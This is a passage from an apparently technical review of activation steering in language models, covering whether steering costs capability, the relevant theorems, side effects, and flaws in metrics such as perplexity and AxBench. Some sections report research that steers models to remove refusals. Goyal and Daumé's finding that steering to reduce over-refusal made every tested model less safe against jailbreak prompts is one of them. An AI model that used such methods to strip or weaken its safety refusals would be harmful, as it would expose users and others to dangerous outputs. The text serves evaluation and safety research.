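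Collecting better data can also have drawbacks that neither axis measures. Cooper and Abrams object to proposals to collect more information about disadvantaged groups, because many of those groups already face heavy surveillance. Dutta and colleagues reply that people who apply for a job or a loan usually want the chance to show more evidence, and that organisations could collect it from everyone.

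### Four questions for a steering result

None of these papers discusses steering. Applying their lessons to it relies on the similarity between the two disputes, and the fairness results aren't evidence about language models. But the papers do suggest four questions to ask when a steered model appears to have lost capability.

1. Does the capability measure score what people care about? A benchmark can play the part of the biased records. Suppose that steering makes a model explain its reasoning before answering, and the scoring program reads only the first letter of the reply. The score drops although the model still knows the answers. Researchers are better placed here than in fairness, because they can often read the replies and score them again, with no need to imagine an ideal world. They could still pick a benchmark to suit their conclusion, so they should choose it before seeing the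 results.

2. Is the baseline fair? Comparing methods at different levels of efficacy repeats the mistake of comparing fairness methods that leave different gaps between groups. The methods should also start from the same model, and researchers should put similar effort into tuning each one. Otherwise the comparison may reward the tuning.

3. Does the study show the whole frontier? One operating point can't distinguish a better method from a weaker push. Cruz and Hardt could compare a thousand models because they had a full curve for the best one. For steering, this means testing many strengths and reporting the results on held-out data.

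4. Does a better method reach points that seemed impossible? If so, the old method caused at least part of the loss, but how much this shows depends on how good the old method was. Beating a badly tuned one is like beating the three-characteristic property model. The new method may also need more training data or computing time, which a plot of efficacy against capability leaves out.

A loss that survives all four questions is probably not an artifact of evaluation, but it could still be specific to the methods tested. Cruz and Hardt's frontier is convincing partly because theory predicts it is near the limit. Without such a theory, repeated failures to beat a frontier are weaker evidence that it is near the limit.

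### Where the analogy fails

Steering studies usually measure the cost by comparison with the unsteered model. The fairness theorem would apply to that cost only if the unsteered model were the most capable one available, and nobody has shown that it is. Developers train language models to predict text and then to do well on various kinds of feedback. Neither goal is the same as scoring well on the benchmark a steering study uses, and training doesn't perfectly achieve either one.

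Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unsteered model scores 70 on a capability test. Among all the versions that editing its activations could produce, including the unedited one, the best scores 74 and the best with the desired behaviour scores 72. The theorem holds, because requiring the behaviour lowers the best possible score by 2 points. Yet steering the model to that version would raise its capability from 70 to 72, so the requirement alone doesn't imply any loss relative to the unsteered model. Yang and colleagues found that some very weak interventions improved unrelated tasks, which is consistent with this. If strong steering always reduces capability, the reason must lie in how language models respond to edits.

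Fairness and accuracy are also more tightly linked than efficacy and capability. When a lender changes a decision to equalise approval rates, that same decision is used to calculate accuracy. Steering studies often measure the behaviour on one set of prompts and capability on another. It is logically possible for a model to behave differently on the first set and answer the second exactly as before, but whether any real method can be that selective is an empirical question. The link is closer when both scores come from the same text, as when a judge rates a steered reply for the behaviour and for fluency.

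Finally, fairness researchers can sometimes calculate the best possible trade-off. For a yes-or-no decision, the best fair rule has a known form, so Sharma and colleagues need only good probabilities to estimate the trade-off curve. Steering has no known equivalent, since a language model has a vast number of possible outputs and nobody has a formula for the best edit to its activations.

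## The view that steering must cost capability

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) make the most fully developed argument that steering must reduce capability. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, they argue that a steering vector pushes the model towards the target behaviour but also adds random noise to its answers on everything else. A second argument is that models reuse the same internal directions for many behaviours, so changing one behaviour always changes others.

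### How steering changes the odds of an answer

To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. It then raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.72. The logits depend on the activations in the final layer, so steering in an earlier layer changes them indirectly.

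Wolf and colleagues measure efficacy with a score B, the probability that the model's answer shows the desired behaviour minus the probability that it shows the opposite. The score runs from −1 to 1. Their first theorem is

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

- r is the steering strength. (Wolf and colleagues use α for something else.)
- B₀ is the score of the unsteered model.
- λ is how far the final activations move for each unit of strength.
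- Δ is the margin. When the final activations move by one unit, the logit of every desired answer rises by at least Δ relative to every undesired one.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse.

At strength r, the desired answers gain at least Δλr over the undesired ones, which multiplies the odds of the behaviour by at least e^(Δλr). Converting those odds to a score between −1 and 1 produces the tanh curve. Near zero, tanh x is almost equal to x, so a model that starts evenly split (B₀ = 0) gains at least about Δλr. If the model almost never shows the behaviour, the curve starts much flatter, with about a fifth of that slope at B₀ = −0.9.

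The proof in the appendix ends with Δλr/2 instead of Δλr, and the algebra supports Δλr/2. The behaviour score still rises linearly at first, but reaching a given guarantee requires twice the steering strength.

### Why random noise lowers accuracy

The other theorem concerns questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, such as a medical genetics question given to a model steered to refuse harmful requests. Wolf and colleagues assume that the edit changes the logits of the plausible answers at random, regardless of which one is correct.

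Random changes to a model's logits can hurt more than they help, even when the increases and decreases are equal in size. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 and two wrong answers have 0.1 each, and an edit raises the logit of one wrong answer by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. The first one's weight grows from 0.1 to 0.27, while the second's shrinks only to 0.04. Together they now weigh 0.31 instead of 0.2, so the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.80 to 0.72. If the logits change by 0.2 instead of 1, it falls only to 0.797. Changes a fifth as large cause about a twenty-fifth of the loss because the effects of the upward and downward changes cancel to first order, leaving a loss roughly proportional to the square of their size.

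The general result is an upper limit on P, the probability of a correct answer after steering:

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε)(1 + (λσβr)²/2))

- P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise that a one-unit move of the final activations adds to the logits.
- β depends on the question. It measures how far the noise typically moves the wrong answers away from the correct one, in units of σ.
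- ε is the share of probability on tokens outside the T most likely ones, which the theorem ignores. With T = 10, ε is usually below 0.1.
- α measures how evenly the noise divides the wrong answers between those that gain on the correct answer and those that lose to it.

Here is what both formulas give when P₀ = 0.8, B₀ = 0, α = 1, ε = 0, Δλ = 1 and λσβ = 1:

| Strength | Behaviour score, at least | The same with the appendix's Δλr/2 | Probability of a correct answer, at most |
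|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

By the published formula, raising steering strength from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.20 to the guaranteed behaviour score and lowers the limit on accuracy by only 0.003. Raising it from 1 to 3 adds 0.23 to the score and lowers the limit by 0.31. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the gain in behaviour justifies the loss in accuracy only when steering is gentle.

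Setting α to 1 is correct when the noise is perfectly balanced, as in the example with two wrong answers. The general proof also has to cover lopsided cases, where α can't exceed 0.5. With α = 0.5, the upper limit at zero strength is 0.89, which is higher than the unsteered model's actual 0.80. The limit doesn't fall below 0.80 until the strength passes 1.4, so the theorem is compatible with no loss up to that point.

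The result also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T for T plausible answers, which is 80% for ten answers and 50% for four. With four options, the noise favours the correct answer over every alternative on a quarter of questions, so steering makes the model more likely to be right, while on another quarter the noise favours every alternative over the correct answer. Averaged over many questions with N options, the probability of a correct answer tends towards at most 1/N, the same as guessing.

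### Tests on Llama models

Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B, which had not been trained to refuse, towards refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements. They steered the chat version, which does refuse, in the opposite direction. They made each steering vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts. At each steering strength, they tested the model on 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements and computed the behaviour score.

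They then applied the same vectors while the models answered 100 questions from each of several MMLU subjects, including international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. They also tested the chat model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

The behaviour scores followed S-shaped curves, and on Llama 2 each had gone from negative to positive by a strength of 2.5. The probability of a correct MMLU answer was highest near zero strength and fell towards 25% in both directions. HumanEval scores also peaked near zero. Fitting the capability formula to the MMLU results gave values of λσβ between 0.33 and 0.66. In the balanced case, with these values, the probability of a correct answer would fall from P₀ = 0.8 to between 0.63 and 0.75 at a strength of 2.5. Wolf and colleagues describe the loss at that strength as "not too great",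 though a drop of up to 17 percentage points might matter to a user.

They also estimated the constants directly from the logits, without using the test scores. This gave 0.1 to 0.4 for λσβ, roughly in line with the fit, but about 0.1 to 0.3 for Δλ, where the fit gave 0.5 to 3. So the theory predicts the shape of the efficacy curve correctly but not its steepness. The parabola in the capability results is weaker evidence than it looks, because any smooth curve with a peak at zero is roughly a parabola near that peak. The MMLU results mainly support the claim that the peak is close to zero, which means these vectors didn't help with unrelated questions.

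### Edits that avoid the noise

The capability theorem depends on the noise being random, and Wolf and colleagues checked this. For each MMLU question, they took the ten most likely tokens and recorded how much steering changed each logit relative to that of the correct answer. The changes formed a rough bell curve, with some favouring the correct answer and some not, and the spread grew in proportion to the steering strength. The assumption describes these vectors well, but nobody had designed them to leave MMLU answers unchanged.

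Combining the two theorems shows how much a better vector could gain. Strength is only a means to an end. The strength needed for a given behaviour score is inversely proportional to Δλ, and the noise at that strength is proportional to λσβ. λ cancels, so what matters is σβ/Δ, the amount of noise for each unit of useful push. In the worked example this ratio is 1. Suppose we keep the guaranteed behaviour score at 0.995 and reduce the ratio:

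| Noise per unit of useful push (σβ/Δ) | Probability of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 1/2 | 0.65 |
| 1/4 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.80 |

At zero the limit is flat, and the theorem no longer implies any loss of capability. In principle, this is easy to arrange on a single question. The differences between the logits of four options depend on just three directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and an edit at right angles to all three leaves the choice between the options unchanged. A fixed vector can't be at right angles to the differences between all tokens, because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. It would only need to be at right angles to the differences that matter for the questions people ask, but whether real vectors can do that needs to be tested. A method can also avoid the loss by recognising unrelated questions and not intervening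 on them, which makes λ zero there.

The theorem therefore covers only vectors whose effect on unrelated answers is random. It also leaves out other possible causes of damage, such as changes in which earlier tokens the model attends to. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights in many small steps, doesn't necessarily add this noise and so has an advantage in preserving helpfulness. In the lending example, demographic parity forces some wrong decisions however the lender achieves it, but here the desired behaviour doesn't force wrong answers to unrelated questions. The damage comes from how steering produces that behaviour.

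### Strength and next-token prediction

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) make a broader claim in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, writing that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". They prove their main results for a simplified language model in which each context has its own freely chosen activations and each token belongs to exactly one concept.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means. In the simplified model, adding it at strength s adds s × M to a token's logit, apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. M is how much more likely the token is after texts that show the concept than after the other texts, on a logarithmic scale. Here is an invented example of steering towards joy:

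| Strength | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | All other words (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls. For example, "happy" first becomes more likely, then less likely as "ecstatic" replaces it. They also prove that tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it. This leaves a range of strengths in which the concept is prominent but the model isn't yet just repeating a few words.

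They measure overall performance by cross-entropy, which is the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale.) Near zero strength, cross-entropy rises by

½ × (average variance of M) × s²

They calculate the variance over the tokens the model might produce in each context, then average over contexts. If all plausible next tokens have the same M, steering does no damage in that context. This variance has the same role as σ in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

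Cross-entropy has to rise in this model because Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so that the unsteered probabilities exactly match the data. Any change to those probabilities makes the predictions worse or leaves them as they were. The analogy with fairness lacked the condition of perfect training, and real models fall short of it.

Cross-entropy is also an awkward measure of lost capability, because the intended effect of steering can raise it. A model steered towards joy assigns higher probability to joyful words, so it predicts ordinary web pages less well even if it does arithmetic as well as before.

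Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models, from a single-layer network with 9 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts that included joy, evil, lying and coding. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was consistently lowest around zero steering strength, rose on both sides, and levelled off when the steering became very strong. The results for how often a concept appeared in the output were messier, and in an appendix they describe the predicted S-curve as "more often true than false". Some of the mismatch came from the judge model, which counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil.

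The levelling-off supports the claim that adding any fixed vector at every token destroys capability at some strength, even if the model isn't perfectly trained. Before a real model computes its logits, it rescales the final activations to a standard size. If the added vector is large enough, it outweighs everything else in those activations, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then stops depending on the prompt, so the model can no longer answer questions. We can infer little from this about useful strengths, since the behaviour usually appears at much lower ones.

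### Side effects on other behaviours

One argument for this view is that a model's activations have a few thousand dimensions, but the model probably needs to keep track of far more concepts than that. It may therefore store concepts in overlapping directions, an idea known as superposition. Steering along one concept's direction would then disturb other concepts. If this overlap were unavoidable, every steering method would have side effects.

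*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects for 67 behaviours, including empathy, using analogies, seeking clarification and detecting harmful intent. The researchers built a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. On Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, and on Qwen2.5-7B 47 did.

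Ong and colleagues steered each model at five strengths on 96 prompts, which ranged from coding requests to angry complaints. They sampled four replies per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 replies per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They chose the range of strengths separately for each behaviour so that the text wouldn't degenerate.

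Side effects were common. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a small control, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the side effects. The ratings are less certain. One of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement reached the preset threshold for only four.

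A single pattern also accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. At one end, replies showed more initiative and gave more examples and explanation, and at the other they were short and punchy. Wolf and colleagues' noise wouldn't look like this, although Ong and colleagues measured styles of reply, not answers to factual questions. Systematic side effects can be useful, and they should be easier to find and correct than noise.

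Overlapping directions explain little of this, since similarity between vectors accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Overlap is also symmetric, so if it caused the side effects, steering A should affect B in much the same way as steering B affects A. But among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

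Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a change travels through the next few layers. Their method got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the side effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Entanglement is clearly real in these models, but the simplest form of superposition doesn't account for it.

### Loss or only change

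None of Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours is a capability test. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers reduced its use of examples by 0.92 points, which is bad for a student but good for someone who wants a quick answer. To show that entanglement reduces capability, we need to know which side effects make the model worse.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, come closer to answering this, because a change in score on most of their tests can be judged as better or worse. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to remove refusals, reduce hallucination (made-up or unsupported answers) or reduce social bias. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering nine areas.

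Some side effects were severe:

- Social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, got worse by up to 76%.
- Commonsense moral judgement fell by up to 26%, most often when the aim was to remove refusals.
- Steering against hallucination changed the models' political answers, from a 25% shift to the right to a 28% shift to the left, depending on the model.

Steering hardly changed reasoning when Siu and colleagues tested it with expert-level and school-level science questions. The average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%. Of the areas tested, reasoning is the closest to what most papers mean by capability. However, their standard procedure discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, so the result applies to fairly gentle steering.

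The entanglement score measures the size of changes but not their direction. If steering raises one test result by 10 points and lowers another by 10, the score is 10, the same as if both had fallen by 10. Some of the changes were improvements. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method reduced hallucination and also improved some social behaviours.

It is still reasonable to expect side effects to be harmful on average, because developers tune a model extensively before release, and a change that ignores this tuning is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. This argument is a looser version of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' assumption that the unsteered model is already optimal. It is most convincing for behaviours that developers tune carefully, such as refusing dangerous requests. It is weaker for reply length, where no setting suits everyone, and for flattery, which training itself can encourage.

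Even harmful entanglement may be avoidable. When Siu and colleagues dropped the filter on settings, steering to remove refusals or reduce hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. They then applied the unfiltered steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the target prompts. For removing refusals, this kept the steering as effective and reduced entanglement to about the filtered level, so much of the entanglement had come from steering on prompts that didn't need it. This worked badly for bias because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so the method also steered on prompts where it shouldn't have.

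## How the choice of capability measure changes the answer

Different measures of capability often disagree on how much capability a model loses when steered and on which steering methods do the most damage, though they should roughly agree if steering makes the model less capable. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found that the ranking of steering methods changed from one side-effect metric to another.

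No steering researcher seems to claim that the whole cost is an artifact of evaluation. A sceptic could defend, at most, the claim that the size of the cost and the ranking of methods depend on the capability measure. That dependence would still matter to anyone who picks a method from a published table.

### Perplexity and fluency

Many steering papers check fluency with perplexity, which can mean either how badly the steered model predicts ordinary text or how badly a separate, unsteered model predicts the steered model's output. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, examined the second measure and found it uninformative about fluency.

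They used four models, three sizes of Qwen3 and one of SmolLM3. Each came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The aim was to make the models bring one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf or the colour blue, into their replies to neutral requests like "Tell a story". Three steering methods competed with two alternatives:

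- CAA, the difference-of-means recipe of Panickssery and colleagues.
- ITI, the method from *Inference-Time Intervention*, which takes its direction from a classifier.
- Linear-AcT, which moves activations with a learned linear map.
- A prompt telling the model that it specialises in the concept.
- A light form of fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept.

Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 replies of up to 100 tokens. A larger language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, fluency and instruction following.

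Macocco and colleagues averaged the results for each pairing of a model with a method, counting "no method" as one of the methods, which gave 48 averages. They compared the measures by rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the 48 pairings in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation with the judge's fluency rating was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words.

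The formula for perplexity explains why it fails:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability that the outside model gives to the first token, p₂ the probability that it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Text scores well on this measure if each token is easy to guess from the ones before it, as tokens in a loop are. Suppose a reply repeats the same four tokens six times. The first four have a probability of 0.02 each, and the other 20, which repeat them, have 0.9 each. The perplexity is 2.1. A varied reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, which is much worse.

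Macocco and colleagues give real examples. The last column shows how close each text is in meaning to the word "carrot", as scored by a program that compares texts. They used this score as a measure of efficacy that takes little compute, and its rank correlation with the judge's concept ratings was 0.97.

| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit | 17.5 | 0.22 |
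| Two plain, correct sentences about carrots | 5.2 | 0.54 |
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.3 | 0.60 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.70 |

The repetitive text beats the two correct sentences on both columns. On a plot with these axes, a setting that made the model repeat itself about carrots would score better on both than one that made it write properly about them, and the trade-off would disappear. The opposite error also occurs. Fine-tuned models often wrote more ornate replies with less predictable words, which worsened their perplexity scores.

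The type-token ratio is a better check here mainly because these methods damaged the text by making it repetitive. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has six distinct words out of ten, and each repetition lowers the ratio. But a random list of different words would get a perfect score. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough to detect subtler damage from future methods.

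The correlation of 0 may also be misleading because it mixes base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned ones wrote text that was both more fluent and higher in perplexity, which could have cancelled out a tendency within each model for more fluent text to have lower perplexity. Perplexity might still be useful for following a single model as steering gets stronger, but the 48 averages can't show this because they contain only one point for each model and method. The result also doesn't apply to the first kind of perplexity, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues used. That kind measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary web pages, which a model that keeps writing about carrots would presumably do very badly.

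### What the judged ratings showed

Replacing perplexity with a judge raises the question of whether the judge's ratings can be trusted. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 of the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What they rated | Agreement between judge and people (kappa) |
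|---|---|
| Presence of the concept | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 0.62 |
| Following the instruction | 0.46 |

On a small shared sample, the human raters agreed with each other at 0.82. The judge was therefore fairly reliable on efficacy and less so on the two ratings that measure damage. Much of the disagreement about following instructions came from replies that defined the word "belief" when the model was asked to "explain a belief". The judge accepted these as full answers, but the human raters mostly didn't. The judge gave its top rating for following instructions to 72% of all replies, so it probably missed some of the damage.

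Even so, the judge's ratings for fluency and instruction-following fell sharply on the base models whenever a steering method succeeded in adding the concept. CAA had the best balance of the three. The loss shows up in both the judge's ratings and the type-token ratio but not in perplexity, so a better measure here reveals the loss rather than removing it.

The instruction-tuned models, by contrast, remained almost perfectly fluent and kept following instructions, but steering hardly added the concept. A reader who saw only their fluency scores would conclude that steering does not harm capability, and would miss that it had almost no effect. Macocco and colleagues describe instruction-tuned models as resistant to steering, and also found that steering had less effect on larger models.

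That resistance isn't universal. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that difference-of-means steering of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, one of the same models, raised the rated intensity of a target emotion from 19.7 to 61.9 out of 100 while the text stayed fluent. The task and set-up were different, though. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream and tried a range of strengths for each emotion, while Macocco and colleagues added it to the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The resistance they found may come more from that set-up than from instruction tuning.

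The ranking of methods also depended on whether the goal was to add a concept or remove one. For adding a concept, prompting and fine-tuning beat all three steering methods on both the concept and fluency. For removing toxic language, all three steering methods beat prompting and fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. Toxicity was the only removal task, and better prompts might close the gap, since the ones used were simple. The study also gives weaker evidence on whether removal reduces capability than on whether it works, because the judge's safety training often stopped it from rating whether a reply to a toxic prompt had followed the instruction.

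### Where to set the bar

Some researchers handle the trade-off by choosing a minimum fluency for the text, discarding every setting that falls below it, and reporting the strongest effect among the rest. This gives each method a single score, but the score depends on the minimum chosen.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* mostly uses a threshold of 85 out of 100 for both fluency and adherence to the prompt. Its researchers concede that this choice is arbitrary, and they repeated the analysis with other thresholds. The table shows how much each method increased the target emotion or personality trait, as a percentage over the unsteered model, averaged over three models. CCS is the paper's own method.

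| Minimum rating | Emotion: CCS | Emotion: CAA | Emotion: Linear-AcT | Personality: CCS | Personality: CAA | Personality: Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 349 | 291 | 161 | 37 | 24 | 26 |
| 75 | 340 | 274 | 161 | 33 | 22 | 24 |
| 85 | 321 | 236 | 161 | 29 | 18 | 24 |
| 90 | 276 | 180 | 158 | 17 | 18 | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 lowered CAA's emotion score by 111 points, CCS's by 73 and Linear-AcT's by only 3. A method's score drops when its best setting no longer meets the threshold and a weaker setting has to be used. Linear-AcT changed emotional tone so mildly that its text never came close to falling below the threshold. On personality, CCS scored highest of the three methods with the threshold at 85, but lowest at 90.

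Part of that reversal comes from how the averages are calculated. On one of the three models, no setting of Linear-AcT met the threshold of 90 for one of the five personality traits, so its average omits that trait. CAA's score held steady at 90 because its average also omits a trait, the one it had handled worst. A strict threshold can make a method look better by excluding its failures from the average.

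The same problem is worse on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards hundreds of varied concepts, which uses ratings from 0 to 2. The researchers kept only the concepts for which every method met a minimum rating on every model. With a minimum of 1.4, 45 of 50 concepts remained. Raising it to 1.6 left 11, and CCS's lead over the next best method fell to 4 percentage points, from 206 with no minimum. No concepts remained at 1.7, which is equivalent to the minimum of 85 out of 100 that the paper uses for emotion and personality.

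How strict a bar of 1.7 is depends on the judge. The team asked 23 people to rate the fluency of 296 AxBench replies. The people gave 77% of the replies the top score, while the judge gave 59% a score of 1. The rank correlation between the people's ratings and the judge's was only 0.19, although both put the five methods in the same order on the combined score. The team attributes the gap to the judge being stricter and people overlooking small faults, such as a reply that stopped mid-sentence at the length limit.

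This is much weaker agreement than Macocco and colleagues found for fluency. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense. Many of the replies in their study were obviously broken and so easy to tell from good ones, whereas a high bar requires ranking replies that are nearly all acceptable, which is hard.

Any threshold also misses losses that don't cross it. If steering lowers fluency from 99 to 86, a threshold of 85 shows no loss.

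### Three ratings in one score

The alternative to a threshold is to combine efficacy and quality into one score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced the best-known rule of this kind. They give the steered model an everyday instruction and have a judge rate its reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present (C), whether the reply relates to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

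score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Wu and colleagues use separate ratings because a judge giving one overall rating tended to ignore a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They added a fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with fragments that mention both the concept and the topic.

| Reply | C | I | F | Ordinary average | AxBench score |
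|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, no concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good answer, concept in passing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Concept throughout, answer drifts | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Concept throughout, no answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The harmonic mean is sensible if the goal is a reply that does everything at once. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to a reply that ignores the user completely. But the harmonic mean also sets an exchange rate between efficacy and capability, and that rate changes with the scores. In the table, a fall in relevance from 2 to 1 lowers the mean by half a point, while a fall from 1 to 0 lowers it by a point and a half.

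Here is an invented example of how that affects a trade-off. At a low steering strength, eight replies in ten are good answers without the concept and two mention it in passing, so the average score is 0.3. At a higher strength, every reply is full of the concept but only loosely relevant and somewhat awkward, with ratings of 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 1 for fluency. The average score is now 1.2, four times as high, although relevance and fluency have both halved. If slightly stronger steering reduces relevance to 0, the score also falls to 0. Quality falls throughout, but someone who sees only the combined score would think that steering steadily improved the model and then suddenly broke it.

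Unsteered models score very low on this scale. The three models in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scored between 0.15 and 0.17 before steering, because a normal answer rarely mentions the concept. Such low scores are reasonable for a measure of steering success, but they mean the AxBench score can't measure capability.

### When the task itself lowers relevance

AxBench pairs concepts with instructions that usually have nothing to do with them, so a model might have to mention fishing while answering a question about tax. Wu and colleagues use a language model to write the prompts for the prompting baseline, and tell it to make sure that replies reference the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question". They generate the training examples for the steering methods in a similar way.

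As steering gets stronger, relevance falls for every method in AxBench, and Wu and colleagues conclude that larger steering vectors harm capabilities. Some of that fall, however, is the intended effect of steering, counted a second time as damage. Replies are limited to 128 tokens, so every sentence about the steered concept, such as fishing, leaves less room to answer a question about tax. A skilled human writer told to mention fishing in the answer would also lose some relevance, at least if it were scored on a scale finer than three points.

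As with demographic parity in the lending example, the requirement itself causes the loss, so a better method couldn't remove it. But we can't infer anything from this loss about steering a model to be more honest or less biased, because those targets don't conflict with answering the question.

A prompted model faces the same odd demand, so we can use its drop in relevance to estimate this built-in loss. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, a prompt raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. RePS, a steering method that learns from examples of preferred replies, raised the concept rating by 0.92 and lowered relevance by 0.48. The demand alone can explain at most about 0.11 of that drop, since the prompted model met it while losing only that much relevance. The AxBench task therefore creates some of the loss, but most of the loss with RePS has another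 cause.

The relevance rating can also miss damage, because it concerns only the topic. Wu and colleagues instruct the judge to disregard coherence and informativeness when it rates relevance. One AxBench instruction gives four quarterly profit figures and asks for the total profit percentage, and the target concept is accountability for one's actions. Steered with Linear-AcT, Qwen3-8B ignored the figures and wrote a short sermon about individual and collective responsibility, which got 0 for relevance. Steered with CCS, the model wrote about "the accountability of each quarter's actions" and how decisions in a quarter shape the outcome. That reply got full marks for relevance and fluency, although it is nonsense as an answer to a maths problem.

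### Damage that standard tests miss

Capability tests can fail more simply by looking in the wrong place. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), distinguish three things that steering should leave alone:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and does as well as before on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity: behaviours closely related to the target stay the same.
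- Robust specificity: those related behaviours also hold up when the inputs change, for example when a user is deliberately trying to get around them.

They reviewed 12 steering methods and benchmarks. Eight had some check of general specificity, two checked control specificity, and none checked robust specificity.

In their own experiment, they applied five steering methods to four instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. They aimed to reduce mistaken refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, without making the models answer harmful requests.

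By the usual tests, the steering worked. Most methods made the models more willing to answer harmless questions. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and fluency did not fall significantly, except with one method on one model. The models also still refused plainly harmful requests in most cases, although Goyal and Daumé had chosen the steering strength partly to preserve those refusals.

On the third kind of test, however, which used prompts written to defeat safety training, the steered models were less safe than the unsteered ones in all 20 combinations of model and method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, and the method that most increased helpfulness on the original test questions also caused the largest drop. Goyal and Daumé suggest that such prompts make the model's activations for harmful requests more similar to those for harmless ones. A vector that makes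 the model more willing to answer harmless questions would then also make it more willing to answer harmful ones.

These results show that an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that steering was harmless, since there was little reason to expect a change in refusals to affect a test of academic knowledge. They cover only one kind of steering on fairly small models, so they don't show that every steering vector does hidden harm of this kind.

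One of the capability results was also uninformative because Gemma-2-2B scored 0.00 on GSM8K before anyone steered it. The model often worked out the right answer but didn't write it in the format that the scoring program required. Since a score of 0 can't fall, the test could not have detected any harm steering did to the model's arithmetic. Goyal and Daumé graded the answers again with looser rules on format and found that the steered and unsteered models did about equally well, so the conclusion that steering caused no loss held up.

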